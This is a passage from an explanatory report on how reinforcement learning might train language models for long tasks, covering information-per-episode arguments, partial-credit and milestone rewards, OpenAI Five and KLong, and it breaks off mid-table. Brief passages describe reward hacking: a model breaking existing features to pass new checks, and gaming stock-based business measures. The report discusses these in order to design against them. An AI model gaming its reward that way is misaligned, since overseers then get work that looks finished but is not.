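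The models also handle problems only slightly longer than those they were trained on. In Yuan et al.'s test, each additional function roughly halved the success rate. If that continued, the pair-trained model would solve a ten-function problem about once in 400 attempts. Learning to combine skills doesn't make up for missing ones either. He et al. tested their chain-trained models on related structures that needed a new operation, and the gains were small compared with training on those structures directly.

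### From chains to plans

In almost all of these puzzles, as in the running-total test, the prompt contains the plan. Countdown is an exception because the player has to find the expression, but all the numbers are visible from the start and nothing changes during play. Every intermediate result in the chains has one correct value, whereas nobody could check in March whether a decision that month to stock more cold drinks was correct, and its result depends on the weather and competitors.

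A final reward is much more informative in a puzzle than in a business. Xu and colleagues found that only 0.43% of the attempts they analysed reached the right final answer with a wrong intermediate value. A correct answer was strong evidence that the earlier step was right, so RL could reinforce that step with little risk of error. A profitable year is far weaker evidence that any particular decision was good, since a hot summer can make a shop profitable even if it chose its products badly.

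Shortening a business simulation also changes which decisions are good. The first two problems in one of Motwani and colleagues' chains form a complete problem with its own correct answer, and solving it is still useful in a longer chain. But a vending simulation that ended after a week would discourage buying stock, as would a reward for daily profit, and a model that mastered it would have to unlearn its reluctance to buy stock to keep the business running for a year.

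## How little information one training episode carries

A chain of five primary-school maths problems ends in a right or wrong answer after a page or two of working. A year of running a vending business also ends in a single result, but takes far more computation. If a training algorithm learns about as much from each result, it learns much less per unit of computation from long tasks. Some researchers conclude that RL will be slow to teach long-horizon skills and will need a lot of computation to do it, however well it works on mathematics.

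### Cotra's effective horizon length

Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, worked out an early version of this argument. She wanted to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning a model that could speed up economic growth about tenfold. She used this formula:

training computation = F × H × K × P^α

P is the model's number of parameters, F is the number of arithmetic operations it performs per second of experience, and K × P^α is the number of data points it needs. H is the effective horizon length, the amount of experience it takes to tell which of two slightly different models is better at the task. Doubling H doubles the computation needed for training.

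One of her examples is a model that learns new video games as quickly as a person. She assumed 3 billion parameters, 10¹¹ operations per second and a horizon of one hour, since people need hours of play to get good at a game. With her estimates of 1,700 for K and 0.8 for α, training takes about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which she priced at $200 million. If one second of play were enough to compare two models, training would cost about $60,000 by the same formula.

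The effective horizon can be longer than an episode. Suppose a good plan for the vending business makes a profit in 55% of simulated years and a bad plan in 45%. One year is then very weak evidence of which plan is better, and it takes about 200 simulated years of each plan to separate them by two standard errors. The effective horizon can also be shorter. Cotra notes that the right reply to a customer on the phone often depends only on what the customer has just said, so a model could learn most of the job without waiting to see how whole calls turn out.

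Cotra called the value of H for transformative AI her biggest source of uncertainty. Her median estimate of the training compute was about 10³¹ operations for a horizon of about half a minute, 3 × 10³⁴ for about nine hours, and 10³⁸ for about a year. She thought a one-year horizon was plausible because a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Natural selection shaped that ability over generations that lasted months or years, so it might take a similar amount of experience to tell a better learner from a worse one.

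She also gave reasons to expect a much shorter horizon, and two of them anticipate the general-skills view. Short-horizon behaviour may generalize to longer horizons, as when a model that has learned the rules of addition can add numbers of any length. Long-horizon behaviour may also be simple enough to learn from a few examples. Cotra imagines an agent that must learn to control a complicated body and then walk left for 10,000 steps to earn a reward. The agent needs many short lessons to learn to walk, but few long ones to learn the single rule "keep going left". If it needs a million data points with a horizon of one step and only 100 with a horizon of 10,000, the average horizon is about two steps.

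In one of her models of such mixtures, the timescales run from one second to about 32 years in tenfold steps, and each gets a fixed share of the data left over by the shorter ones. The average horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%. The share represents how well short skills carry over to longer timescales. Because the formula takes the share as an input, it shows how much the cost depends on carry-over, but not whether carry-over happens.

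Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, tested the effect of horizon length in a toy setting. A small network labelled handwritten digits and received an immediate reward for each correct label. The researchers then made the algorithm spread the credit for each reward over earlier labels too, with horizons of 1 to 256 labels. Earlier labels can't affect later digits, so a longer horizon only added noise. Lengthening the horizon mostly changed the coefficient, not the exponent, of the formula that relates the best model size to the computation available. This fits Cotra's assumption that a longer horizon multiplies the computation needed for training by the same factor at every model size. But nothing in the task had delayed consequences, so the experiment measured the effect of noisier credit and didn't test how hard it is to learn strategy.

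### The information in a pass or a fail

Cotra's formula measures cost in experience. More recent versions of the argument measure what a model gets for that cost, in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. More generally, a result that had probability q carries log₂(1/q) bits, so surprising results carry more information than expected ones. If a model passes a task with probability p, the average information in a pass-or-fail result is:

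H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here H is the standard symbol for entropy and is unrelated to Cotra's horizon. At p = 0.5, a result carries 1 bit. At p = 0.01, a success carries 6.6 bits, but 99 attempts in 100 fail, and each failure carries about 0.014 bits, so the average is 0.08 bits per attempt.

Supervised learning, including the text prediction in pre-training, is different because it gives the model the right answer whatever the model would have guessed. The table compares reinforcement learning and supervised learning for a one-token answer.

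| Chance that the model's guess is right | Bits from learning whether the guess was right | Bits from seeing the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 5% | 0.29 | 4.3 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0002 | 16.6 |

An untrained model would be in the bottom row, because language models choose from roughly 100,000 tokens. If every tenfold improvement takes a similar amount of training, a model that learned only by RL would spend most of its training in the lower rows, where it learns almost nothing from each attempt. Pre-training first gets the model to succeed some of the time, and RL can then reinforce those successes.

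A capable model has the same problem on a long task. If it must get 20 steps right in a row, with a 50% chance on each, it succeeds so rarely that an attempt carries only about 0.00002 bits, and collecting one bit would take about 50,000 attempts. Starting with short chains and gradually lengthening them helps by keeping the pass rate high.

An episode also carries little information when the pass rate is very high. It carries 0.08 bits whether the model passes the task 99% of the time or 1% of the time. This matters for long tasks because they require extremely low error rates on each step, and each episode provides less information as a model approaches that level.

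The entropy of a result is also only an upper limit on how much the model can learn from it. In the example of the two business plans, if the model tries both plans equally often, a profit and a loss are equally likely overall, so the result has an entropy of one bit. But only about 0.007 bits of that are information about which plan is better, and the rest comes from luck. Luck has almost no such effect on the result of a mathematics problem.

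### Bits per unit of computation

The pass rate limits how much a model can learn from one attempt, and the length of the attempt determines what that costs. The two combine in a simple identity:

bits per FLOP = samples per FLOP × bits per sample

Suppose a model passes each of two tasks half the time. One is a mathematics problem that takes 10,000 tokens, and the other is an agent task that takes a million. Each graded attempt provides at most 1 bit of information, which is 0.0001 bits per token for the mathematics problem and 0.000001 for the agent task. Pre-training on text provides perhaps 3 bits per token, which would be 30,000 bits over the length of the mathematics problem and 3 million over the length of the agent task.

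These figures come from Toby Ord's essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). Ord concludes that moving from pre-training to RL cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. The low end applies to attempts of about a thousand tokens, and the high end to agent tasks that take a skilled person about an hour and a half.

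Ord guessed some of the inputs, because laboratories rarely publish the length of their training episodes. For mathematics, he used DeepSeek-R1, which took about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem in its first version and 23,000 in a later one. For agent tasks, he started from METR's tests of OpenAI's o3, which allowed about 16 million tokens per task, including the text the model read. He guessed that the model's own output would typically be a million tokens.

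Ord's figure of 3 bits per token for pre-training is also rough. Specifying one token out of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but the preceding text makes most tokens fairly predictable, so a well-trained model learns much less from each. As a check, Ord divided the storage in GPT-4's weights by the number of tokens in its training data and again got about 3 bits. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), an article by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, cites experiments in which networks stored only 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, and with Ord's estimate of a trillion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, GPT-4 could have kept only about 0.2 bits per token. That is still 200,000 times the upper limit for a million-token attempt, so Ord's general point doesn't depend on getting these numbers right.

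A finer score or partial credit for progress raises the limit, but perhaps not by much. Even the exact ranking of eight vending businesses by final balance contains only about 15 bits. Ord expects the problem to get worse as laboratories train models to work independently for longer. He quotes Steve Newman, who says of training for month-long projects that one bit of learning per month is "a slow way to make progress."

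### How much a few bits can do

R1-Zero's training run is hard to reconcile with a pessimistic reading of these numbers. Its 5.3 million attempts supplied at most 5.3 million bits, less than a megabyte, yet the model's accuracy on the AIME rose fivefold. So the value of what RL adds to a model isn't proportional to its size in bits.

Ord acknowledges that much of the information in web text is nearly worthless, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, while the success or failure of an attempt is almost always relevant to the task. His figures are also upper limits on how much a model could learn, and either kind of training may fall short of them.

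Thinking Machines Lab has the most direct evidence that RL gives a model little information. The article concerns low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's weights as they are and trains a small addition to them:

W′ = W + γBA

W is one of the model's original weight matrices, γ is a constant, and B and A are thin matrices whose product has the same shape as W. At rank 1, the lowest possible rank, B is a single column of numbers and A is a single row. For Llama-3.1-8B, this leaves about 3 million numbers to train, less than 0.04% of the total. In RL on two sets of mathematics problems, rank-1 training reached the same accuracy as training all the weights. But in supervised training on enough data, low-rank additions fell behind full training, apparently because they had reached their capacity.

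The researchers had predicted the RL result. In the type of RL they used, each attempt changes the weights by the product of a direction and an advantage. The direction is the change that would make the attempt more likely, and it depends only on what happened in the attempt. Only the advantage, a single number, depends on the reward. An update therefore can't carry more information about what is rewarded than that number contains, whatever the model's size. One of their runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, which gives at most 320,000 bits. Even the rank-1 addition had nearly ten times as many numbers as that.

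This argument is incomplete for agent tasks because the limit applies only to what a model learns from the reward. A year of the vending business also contains thousands of messages from suppliers and customers, which carry a great deal of information about how the business works. Thinking Machines Lab notes that training a model to predict what it observes might extract far more from each episode, and that the limit of about one bit may apply only to the kind of RL now in use.

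Counting bits also helps explain why so few can be enough. Choosing one approach from a thousand that a model already knows takes only about 10 bits, if the results are clear. The opening word "Alright", which recovered 35% of the gain from RL in Zhang, Lu and colleagues' experiment, takes at most about 17 bits to specify. If pre-training has already given a model the habits of a competent manager, RL only has to select them, and a few long episodes might be enough. A rule such as checking for unpaid invoices before placing a large order is short, applies to almost any business, and could be learned from one bad year. Learning to manage a business from nothing would take far more information than RL on long episodes could practically supply.

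RL needs little information to select among a model's existing habits, which favours the general-skills view, but Ord suggests that the lack of information limits how broadly RL improves a model. Pre-training covered thousands of subjects that nobody had chosen, so each new model had abilities that surprised its developers. RL produces deep skill in the tasks a laboratory selects, and Ord expects less improvement elsewhere. He points to DeepMind's game-playing systems, where training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. However, those systems had no pre-training on text, so they had little general knowledge for RL to draw on. The experiments on transfer between subjects partly support Ord, since RL on mathematics often helped with code but did much less for medicine, law and finance.

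### Returns to more RL

Bits are an indirect measure. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, another 2025 paper by Ord, looks at how much RL computation improves performance and compares it with inference computation, the computation a model uses when it answers, which grows as the model reasons for longer. The comparison uses two charts OpenAI had published of o1's accuracy on the AIME. Accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% with a hundred times more inference computation, and from about 33% to 66% with a hundred times more RL computation, roughly half the gain. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% by RL alone would take 10,000 times more RL computation.

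In OpenAI's chart for o3, accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% as RL computation grew 10,000-fold, which fits this estimate. Ord also found that o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same accuracy. Since o3 had about ten times as much RL, a tenfold increase in RL was worth about a threefold increase in inference, which is the same ratio.

Ord compared RL with pre-training using earlier estimates that a thousandfold increase in inference compute improves performance about as much as a hundredfold increase in training compute. If RL needs twice as many factors of ten as inference for the same improvement, matching a hundredfold increase in pre-training compute would take a millionfold increase in RL compute.

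The early gains nevertheless required little extra computation. RL used so little at first that a tenfold increase might raise a model's total training computation from 1.01 to 1.1 times that of pre-training. Once RL uses as much computation as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought in late 2025 that the leading laboratories were close to that point, and that there might be one or two more jumps in reasoning ability that required little extra computation.

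The charts mostly measure competition mathematics, so they are weak evidence about RL on long tasks. They also leave out RL's effect on how much reasoning a model can use productively, which matters more for long tasks than for short ones. In one comparison Ord gives, RL let a model make productive use of about 30 times as many tokens, and he thinks most of the improvement came from this. A commenter on *How well does RL scale* (2025), the forum version of his paper, replied that the purpose of RL is to make a model capable of things it couldn't do before with any amount of extra thinking. A model that loses track of its work after an hour benefits little from running for a year. If RL makes the extra time useful, comparing RL with inference as alternative ways to spend money understates RL's value for long tasks. Ord agrees that RL makes longer reasoning possible, but stresses that users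 then have to pay for that reasoning every time they run the model.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, questions his 10,000-fold estimate because it rests on slopes read from a few points, and the original charts omit the exact amounts of computation. Ord found a version of the o1 charts with the relative amounts marked, which answers part of this objection, but he still had data from only one company. Epoch AI also argues that RL has probably become more efficient since o1 and o3. In one study of RL scaling, accuracy rose more than twice as steeply with computation under a newer algorithm as under GRPO. If o1's slope doubled, 100 times more RL would achieve what Ord thought would take 10,000 times more. But that study used far less computation than OpenAI did, and its result may not hold at a larger scale.

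Epoch AI's other objection is that the price of a given level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year. In April 2025, scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens. By December it took 5 million and cost about a third as much. The same trend should make long training episodes cheaper, since a model that needs fewer tokens for the same work finishes sooner. Epoch AI warns that the trend may be partly an artefact of benchmarks, on which small, cheap models tend to look better than they are.

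### When attempts get longer

Ord at first attributed RL's poor returns to how little information it provides. A commenter named Jacob pointed out in the discussion of *How well does RL scale* that this doesn't follow, and Ord accepted the point. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much computation as pre-training for the same information, a graph of performance against the logarithm of computation would shift sideways but stay just as steep. The slope would be shallower only if the information gained per unit of computation fell as training went on.

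Longer attempts could cause such a fall. R1-Zero's solutions grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over some 8,000 training steps, by roughly one token per step. If the length of an attempt grows in proportion to the number of steps so far, the computation used by step T is proportional to:

1 + 2 + 3 + … + T ≈ T²/2

A hundred times the computation then allows only ten times as many steps. If performance rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, it rises half as fast with computation as it would if attempts stayed the same length. Jacob's general rule is that if attempt length grows as the kth power of the number of steps, the slope is divided by k + 1.

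This would account for only part of the disadvantage that Ord estimated. By his estimate, RL must increase a millionfold to match a hundredfold increase in pre-training, which is three times as many factors of ten. Jacob guessed that this ratio would eventually be between 1.5 and 2, which would reduce Ord's million to between 1,000 and 10,000. He expected some of the improvement to come from better training problems. Computation was cheap to increase in the early days of RL, so laboratories probably increased it faster than they increased the supply of problems, and models may have overfitted to the ones they had.

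Jacob and Ord were discussing mathematics, where longer solutions are a side effect of training that a laboratory can limit. In long-horizon work, longer attempts are the aim, so a laboratory that moves from one-hour to one-month tasks will need more computation for each result, though it can choose how many results it needs.

### Millions of long attempts or thousands

Ord's figures allow a rough estimate of the bill. He guessed a million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour and a half. If longer tasks use tokens at the same rate, and a model makes either 10,000 attempts or as many as R1-Zero did, the totals are:

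| Human working time per task | Tokens per attempt | Tokens for 10,000 attempts | Tokens for 5.3 million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours | 1 million | 10 billion | 5.3 trillion |
| 1 month (160 hours) | 107 million | 1.1 trillion | 570 trillion |
| 1 year (1,920 hours) | 1.3 billion | 13 trillion | 6,800 trillion |

For comparison, Ord puts GPT-4's pre-training at about 10 trillion tokens. Each token takes somewhat more compute in RL, because the model has to generate it before learning from it. Even so, a run of R1-Zero's size on 90-minute agent tasks would be comparable to a pre-training run from 2023. The same number of month-long tasks would take more than 50 times as much compute as that pre-training run, but 10,000 of them would take about a tenth as much.

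The information argument therefore implies that long episodes are too expensive to be the main source of a model's skills, but it doesn't rule out long-horizon RL. The cost is manageable if a model needs thousands of long episodes rather than millions. Thousands may be enough, since one run on agent tasks improved performance on long tasks with only about 14,000 graded attempts. These estimates also assume that the environment can run as fast as the model needs. That may be true in simulation, where a year may pass in hours, but a real company can't provide 10,000 separate year-long episodes.

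The argument gives a strong reason to train on short tasks first, and doing so adds little compute. If a laboratory makes the same number of attempts at each length and doubles the length at each stage, all the earlier stages together use less compute than the last one. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) cites Hilton and colleagues' scaling results to support a similar policy for agents, in which the number of turns allowed in training adapts to the agent's competence.

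But short tasks lose much of their advantage as a model masters them. A model that gets 99.9% of single steps right completes a chain of 693 steps half the time. One attempt at the whole chain then yields 1 bit of information, while grading the same 693 steps separately yields about 8 bits in total, since each result is almost certain in advance. For the same computation, the short tasks therefore provide only about 8 times more information, although the chain is 693 times longer than a single step. With group-relative training in groups of eight attempts, more than 99% of the groups on single steps would be all correct and have no effect on the update, while more than 99% of the groups on the full chain would contain both successes and failures. Grading single steps also provides no information about how to combine them, which the models in the puzzle experiments had failed to learn from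 practising steps separately.

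## Rewarding partial progress on long tasks

A laboratory can have the model attempt the whole task and reward the parts it gets right along the way, instead of grading isolated steps or waiting for the final result. The model then practises combining its skills and still gets feedback soon after it acts. In the vending business, the laboratory might reward a well-judged order in March, before the final bank balance is known. If such rewards taught a model to do well over the whole year, the long-run-training view would be right that models need to practise long tasks, but wrong that they have to learn from long-run outcomes.

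### When every attempt fails

Group-relative training learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same score. If each of G attempts passes with probability q, the chance of such a silent group is:

qᴳ + (1 − q)ᴳ

Mehta and colleagues calculate that all eight attempts in a group fail 43% of the time when the model's pass rate on a task is 10%, and 66% of the time when it is 5%. At a pass rate of 1%, the same formula gives 92%. Long tasks often have pass rates this low, so most of the computation spent on them can be wasted.

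Partial credit is simple to give on coding tasks, because a program can check each requirement separately. For their 1,700 training tasks, Mehta and colleagues based the reward on the fraction of the requested checks that an attempt passed. Suppose a task has 12 checks, and eight attempts pass 0, 0, 3, 3, 6, 6, 9 and 9 of them. With a pass-or-fail reward, every attempt scores 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. With partial credit, the attempts that pass nine checks get an advantage of about +1.34 and those that pass none get about −1.34, so the model can learn from the better attempts even though none of them succeeded.

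Partial credit invites a particular abuse. A model that has to add discounts to an online shop might pass the new checks with code that breaks refunds. If the reward were an average over all the tests, breaking one old feature to meet two new requirements would pay. Mehta and colleagues prevented this with a gate:

R = g × (F₁ + F₂ + … + Fₙ) / n

Here n is the number of checks on the requested behaviour, each F is a score between 0 and 1 on one check, and g is 1 if the attempt passes every test of existing behaviour and 0 otherwise. So an attempt that passes all 12 checks on the requested behaviour but fails one of 100 tests of existing behaviour scores 0. In the example with eight attempts, if one of the two best had broken an existing feature, its advantage would have dropped from +1.34 to about −1.07.

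With the gate, a group still provides no training signal if every attempt in it breaks something, however much the attempts achieved. The gate also protects only behaviour covered by tests, and 700 of the tasks had no such tests. The model improved on six outside benchmarks after this training, but comparing the model before and after can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the tasks.

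### Milestones in a simulated household

Even with partial credit, each attempt gets a single score, so the update reinforces the attempt's mistakes along with its good decisions. In *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how much harm this does when only finishing is rewarded, using GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as heating or cleaning an object. Between 39% and 47% of attempts completed part of a chore and earned nothing for it. The same action in the same situation often received credit in one attempt and blame in another, depending on what happened later. At the worst point in training, this affected more than 40% of the actions that appeared in several attempts.

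Their method, BEACON, divides each attempt at milestones, such as picking up an object or finishing heating it. A program detects these by looking for patterns in the simulator's messages. An action that comes d steps before a milestone earns:

R × 0.95ᵈ

BEACON rewards the actions that lead up to each milestone, and an action ten steps before the milestone earns about 60% as much as the action that completes it. Actions after the last milestone earn nothing. BEACON compares each action's reward with the average reward per step among attempts that reached the same milestone, so a later failure doesn't count against an early success. It then adds the difference to the usual GRPO advantage, which still depends on whether the model finished the whole task.

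| Model and method (success in %) | Short chores | Medium chores | Long chores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO | 76.7 | 73.9 | 53.5 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, BEACON | 96.8 | 87.0 | 92.9 |
| 7 billion parameters, GRPO | 84.1 | 79.7 | 64.7 |
| 7 billion parameters, BEACON | 95.1 | 94.9 | 90.0 |

BEACON helped most on long chores, but "long" means only that the best route takes more than seven actions, and episodes stopped after 30. For each model and method that Wang and colleagues list, the score on long chores is also identical to the score on two-object chores, so the larger gain may be due as much to the type of chore as to its length. The results come from a single random seed.

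BEACON's results depended heavily on the choice of milestones. Dividing attempts at random points instead lowered the smaller model's average success rate from 91.4% to 74.2%, close to GRPO's 72.8%. Ignoring half of the real milestones lowered it only to 82.8%.

Removing the final outcome from the calculation and keeping only the milestone rewards reduced success on ALFWorld to 23.4%, far below ordinary GRPO. Wang and colleagues explain that milestone rewards alone can reinforce actions that reach a milestone but lead to failure later. On WebShop, a simulated online store where the model has to find and buy a particular product, the same change reduced success only from 75.6% to 67.9%, still above GRPO's 56.8%. WebShop's milestones are pages on the way to the right product, so reaching them is closer to success.

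BEACON also assumes that once a model reaches a milestone, how it got there hardly matters. This is reasonable for picking up a cup, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it is less accurate when resources carry over from one stage to the next, which happens constantly in a vending business. For example, a model could reach a monthly sales target by selling all its stock and start the next month with empty machines.

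### Credit for points in a solution

Rewards for partial progress can favour near misses over real solutions. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove this bias. A language model breaks a reference solution into points, which are intermediate results such as a lemma or the value of an unknown. A second model judges how many of these points an attempt has reached.

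Suppose a reference solution has ten points, the last of which is the answer. One attempt follows the reference through nine points and then fails. Another takes a different route and reaches the correct answer after passing through only two of the other points. Simply counting the points reached would score the failed attempt 9 and the successful one 3. To fix this, Fu and colleagues record which points depend on which others, and count a point as reached once the attempt has reached everything that depends on it. An attempt that gets the correct answer then receives all ten points, whatever route it took.

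Fu and colleagues divide each attempt into segments, usually four of equal length, and reward each segment for the number of points it adds. These rewards sum to the attempt's final point count, so an attempt can earn the maximum only by reaching the answer. They prove that the best strategy is then the same as under outcome rewards, provided that some strategy reaches the answer every time.

That condition may not hold on hard tasks. A model that always reaches nine points but never the answer earns an average of 9. A riskier approach that finds the answer half the time and otherwise reaches no points earns an average of 5, although it is the only one that solves the problem. An older technique, potential-based shaping, avoids this bias by taking back the partial credit when an attempt fails. But all failed attempts then have the same total, so the model can't learn from comparing totals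 within a group of failures.

Separate rewards for each segment also reduce noise. Fu and colleagues analyse a task with n sub-problems. The model solves each sub-problem with probability p, provided it has solved any others that sub-problem depends on. With outcome rewards, the signal-to-noise ratio of an update is proportional to p^(n/2). If p is 0.5, going from 10 sub-problems to 20 cuts the ratio by a factor of 32. Rewarding the whole attempt for the fraction solved cuts it by a factor of only about 1.4. With a reward for each sub-problem, the ratio stays roughly the same if each sub-problem depends on the one before, and rises if the sub-problems are independent.

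The team tested this on artificial word problems that required 8, 16 or 24 operations, using a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

| Training reward (success in %) | 8 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 13.4 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Correct final answer | 68.4 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| Logical correctness of each segment | 32.9 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| Points reached, one reward per attempt | 75.8 | 33.4 | 8.9 |
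| Points reached, one reward per segment | 65.2 | 41.5 | 19.1 |

Segment rewards gave no benefit on the shortest problems but about doubled the success rate on the longest. Rewarding logical correctness did badly at every length. Fu and colleagues argue that a step can be correct without bringing the answer closer.

A harder test used 382 mathematics problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed 16 times in a row. Training attempts ended after about 4,000 tokens, too few for the model to solve any of the problems before training. With 16,000 tokens at test time, the model solved 0.4% of the problems both before and after training with GRPO, and 3.5% after training with progressive point matching. The share solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 2.3% to 14.8%. These scores are low, and they come from the same problems the model had trained on. With an easier set of problems,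 where outcome rewards also worked, the method did slightly better than GRPO on held-out problems (45.9% to 44.1%) but worse on the 2025 AIME (53.5% to 56.0%).

Results on the hard problems show that a model can learn something useful from episodes that stop before the task is finished. A second model, trained with 8,000 tokens, enough for an occasional success, did about equally well at 16,000 tokens. It had learned to guess an answer early, which the model with no chance of finishing had no incentive to do. The correction for alternative routes made less difference than the theory might suggest. Without it, accuracy was 2.1% instead of 3.5% after training with the shorter limit, and 4.1% instead of 3.9% after training with the longer one.

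### Comparing steps with past successes

Progressive point matching needs a reference solution for every task, and BEACON needs a list of milestones. Hindsight Policy Optimization, which Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Outcomes to Actions*, needs only examples of successful attempts. It gives more credit to steps that resemble those in successful attempts, including useful steps in failed attempts.

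A small language model converts each step and its context into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. Two differently worded searches for the name of the US president would end up close together. The algorithm compares the distribution of the model's steps with the distribution of steps from successful attempts, by finding the cheapest way to shift one onto the other. This calculation also produces a score for each step. Steps with similar meanings have to get similar scores, which reduces noise but introduces some bias. The final advantage is:

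A = (A_episode + ω × A_step) / (1 + ω)

A_episode is the usual GRPO advantage, A_step is the normalized score for the step, and ω sets their relative weight. Jiang and colleagues set ω to 0.5, so the step score has a third of the total weight.

With this method, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 44.1% accuracy on seven sets of questions that required web-style searches, compared with 39.5% with GRPO. On TextCraft, a text game about making items from raw materials, it succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 87% with GRPO. The tasks were short, with at most four turns for the searches and 30 for the game. The scores come from whichever saved version of the model did best on the test, which inflates the results for every method.

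One version of the method compares steps with eight stored successes for each question instead of successes from the current group, so the model can still learn when every new attempt fails. In a test with a 3-billion-parameter model, Jiang and colleagues removed the outcome reward entirely, and the result was only slightly worse. Outcomes still affected training, because they had determined which attempts were stored. The stored attempts came from the starting model, so the method has nothing to compare with on a task that this model never completes. A new strategy may also score badly at first because it differs from earlier successes. For the vending business, the stored successes would include years that were profitable only by luck.

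### OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five, the best-known case of strategy learned from dense rewards, predates all this work. It played Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five, and beat the reigning world champions in April 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the system. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and each of the system's players took around 20,000 actions in that time. Researchers who knew the game designed rewards for collecting gold, gaining experience, staying alive and destroying enemy buildings, as well as for winning. They subtracted the other team's rewards so that the two sides couldn't both gain reward by avoiding each other and collecting gold.

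OpenAI also lengthened the system's horizon during training. RL systems usually discount later rewards, and OpenAI's 2018 announcement of the project gives the discount as a half-life, the delay that halves a reward's value. Over one run, the half-life rose from 46 seconds to five minutes, which raised the value of a reward five minutes away from about 1% of its full value to half. Berner and colleagues later continued training a skilled version of the system with longer horizons. Its win rate rose, but the gains became smaller as the horizon became very long.

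The system learned to accept losses for the sake of later gains. It regularly gave up a part of the map that it could easily have defended to take a more valuable part from the enemy. So dense rewards and a gradually lengthening horizon can produce strategic play over tens of minutes, even without pre-training on text. Rewarding only the outcome can also work, though less well. In a one-on-one version of the game, OpenAI trained an agent that it rewarded only for winning. This agent learned about ten times more slowly and reached the level of a semi-professional, below that of OpenAI's best agent.

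The simulator and self-play made much of this possible. By April 2019, the system had played about 45,000 years of Dota, or roughly half a billion games. It played mostly against its current self and otherwise against older versions, so its opponents improved as it did. Evenly matched players each win about half the time, which is when the result of a game is most informative. Running a vending business doesn't adjust in this way, because customers don't become harder to please as the model improves.

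### Choosing a measure of progress

All of these methods depend on a person or a stronger model to identify what counts as progress. Programmers wrote the checks, researchers chose the milestones, and Gemini models supplied the reference solutions and points for the hard mathematics problems. Training then optimizes the chosen measure, including any mistakes in it. The collapse on ALFWorld shows that this can fail badly even in a simple household simulation, and that a final outcome can correct a flawed measure. A laboratory might therefore use dense rewards for most of the learning and a smaller number of complete episodes to correct them, which fits the intermediate view.

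A good measure for the vending business would be hard to design. Counting unsold stock at its purchase price would keep a daily reward from discouraging purchases, but the model could fill a warehouse with drinks nobody wants without being penalized until the end of the year. A better measure would discount stock that is less likely to sell, but the designer would then have to predict demand, which is much of what the model is supposed to learn.

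## Training on tasks that last for hours

Most of the experiments so far used short episodes, but since 2025 several laboratories have run RL on agent tasks that take hours, mainly in programming and research. None of these tasks is as long as running a vending business for a year, and most still end in a test or marking scheme that a computer can apply. But these runs show what changes when episodes get long, and how much of a model's skill at long tasks comes from RL.

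### One episode from start to finish

In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe training a 106-billion-parameter model to reproduce machine-learning research. In each task, the model receives a published paper and has to write code that repeats the paper's work.

An episode begins in a sandbox, a computing environment where the model can run programs without affecting other systems. The team's service could run more than 10,000 sandboxes at once, with over 80 research software packages already installed. The team blocked access to the paper's official code so that the model couldn't copy it.

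The model then works in turns, calling a tool in each one, for example to open a file or run a program. The harness, the software that supplies the model's tools, prompts and control loop, carries out the call and returns the result. Turns come quickly early in an episode, while the model reads the paper and writes code, and slow down later because the model spends more time waiting for experiments to finish.

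After a few hours, the record of the model's work no longer fits in its context window, the amount of text it can take into account at one time. Written answers to mathematics problems are rarely that long. For training, Liu, Ma and colleagues cut the record into overlapping pieces that each fit in the window. Every piece begins with the task and the part where the model reads the paper, followed by a different stretch of the work.

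A second language model grades the code against a rubric, a tree of specific requirements that another model wrote from the paper and its official code. The rubric gives partial credit, so an unfinished attempt can still earn a useful score. The training judge was an open model, while the benchmark's own judge was OpenAI's o3-mini. With its own rubrics, the training judge graded more leniently, giving GPT-5 a score of 60.7 instead of 52.3, but it ranked three test models in the same order.

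The update then works much as in GRPO, except that the judge gives each piece its own reward, and the update compares that reward with the average over all pieces from all attempts at that paper.

A full reproduction can take more than 12 hours, which the team considered too long for RL. They stopped every attempt after two hours in the first stage of RL, four in the second and six in the third. Most attempts then ended at the same moment, so the judge received them together while the machines running the model stood idle. The team solved this by starting the next round of attempts during grading and carrying unfinished attempts forward.

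### How much KLong gained from imitation

KLong went through two stages of supervised training before RL. The first used general examples from coding, mathematics, search and common knowledge. For the second, Claude 4.5 Sonnet produced thousands of long attempts at reproducing papers. The team selected good ones, cut them into overlapping pieces in the same way, and trained KLong to imitate them.

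They tested each stage on PaperBench, a set of 20 papers with rubrics that the papers' authors wrote.

| Stage of training | PaperBench score | Change |
|---|---|---|
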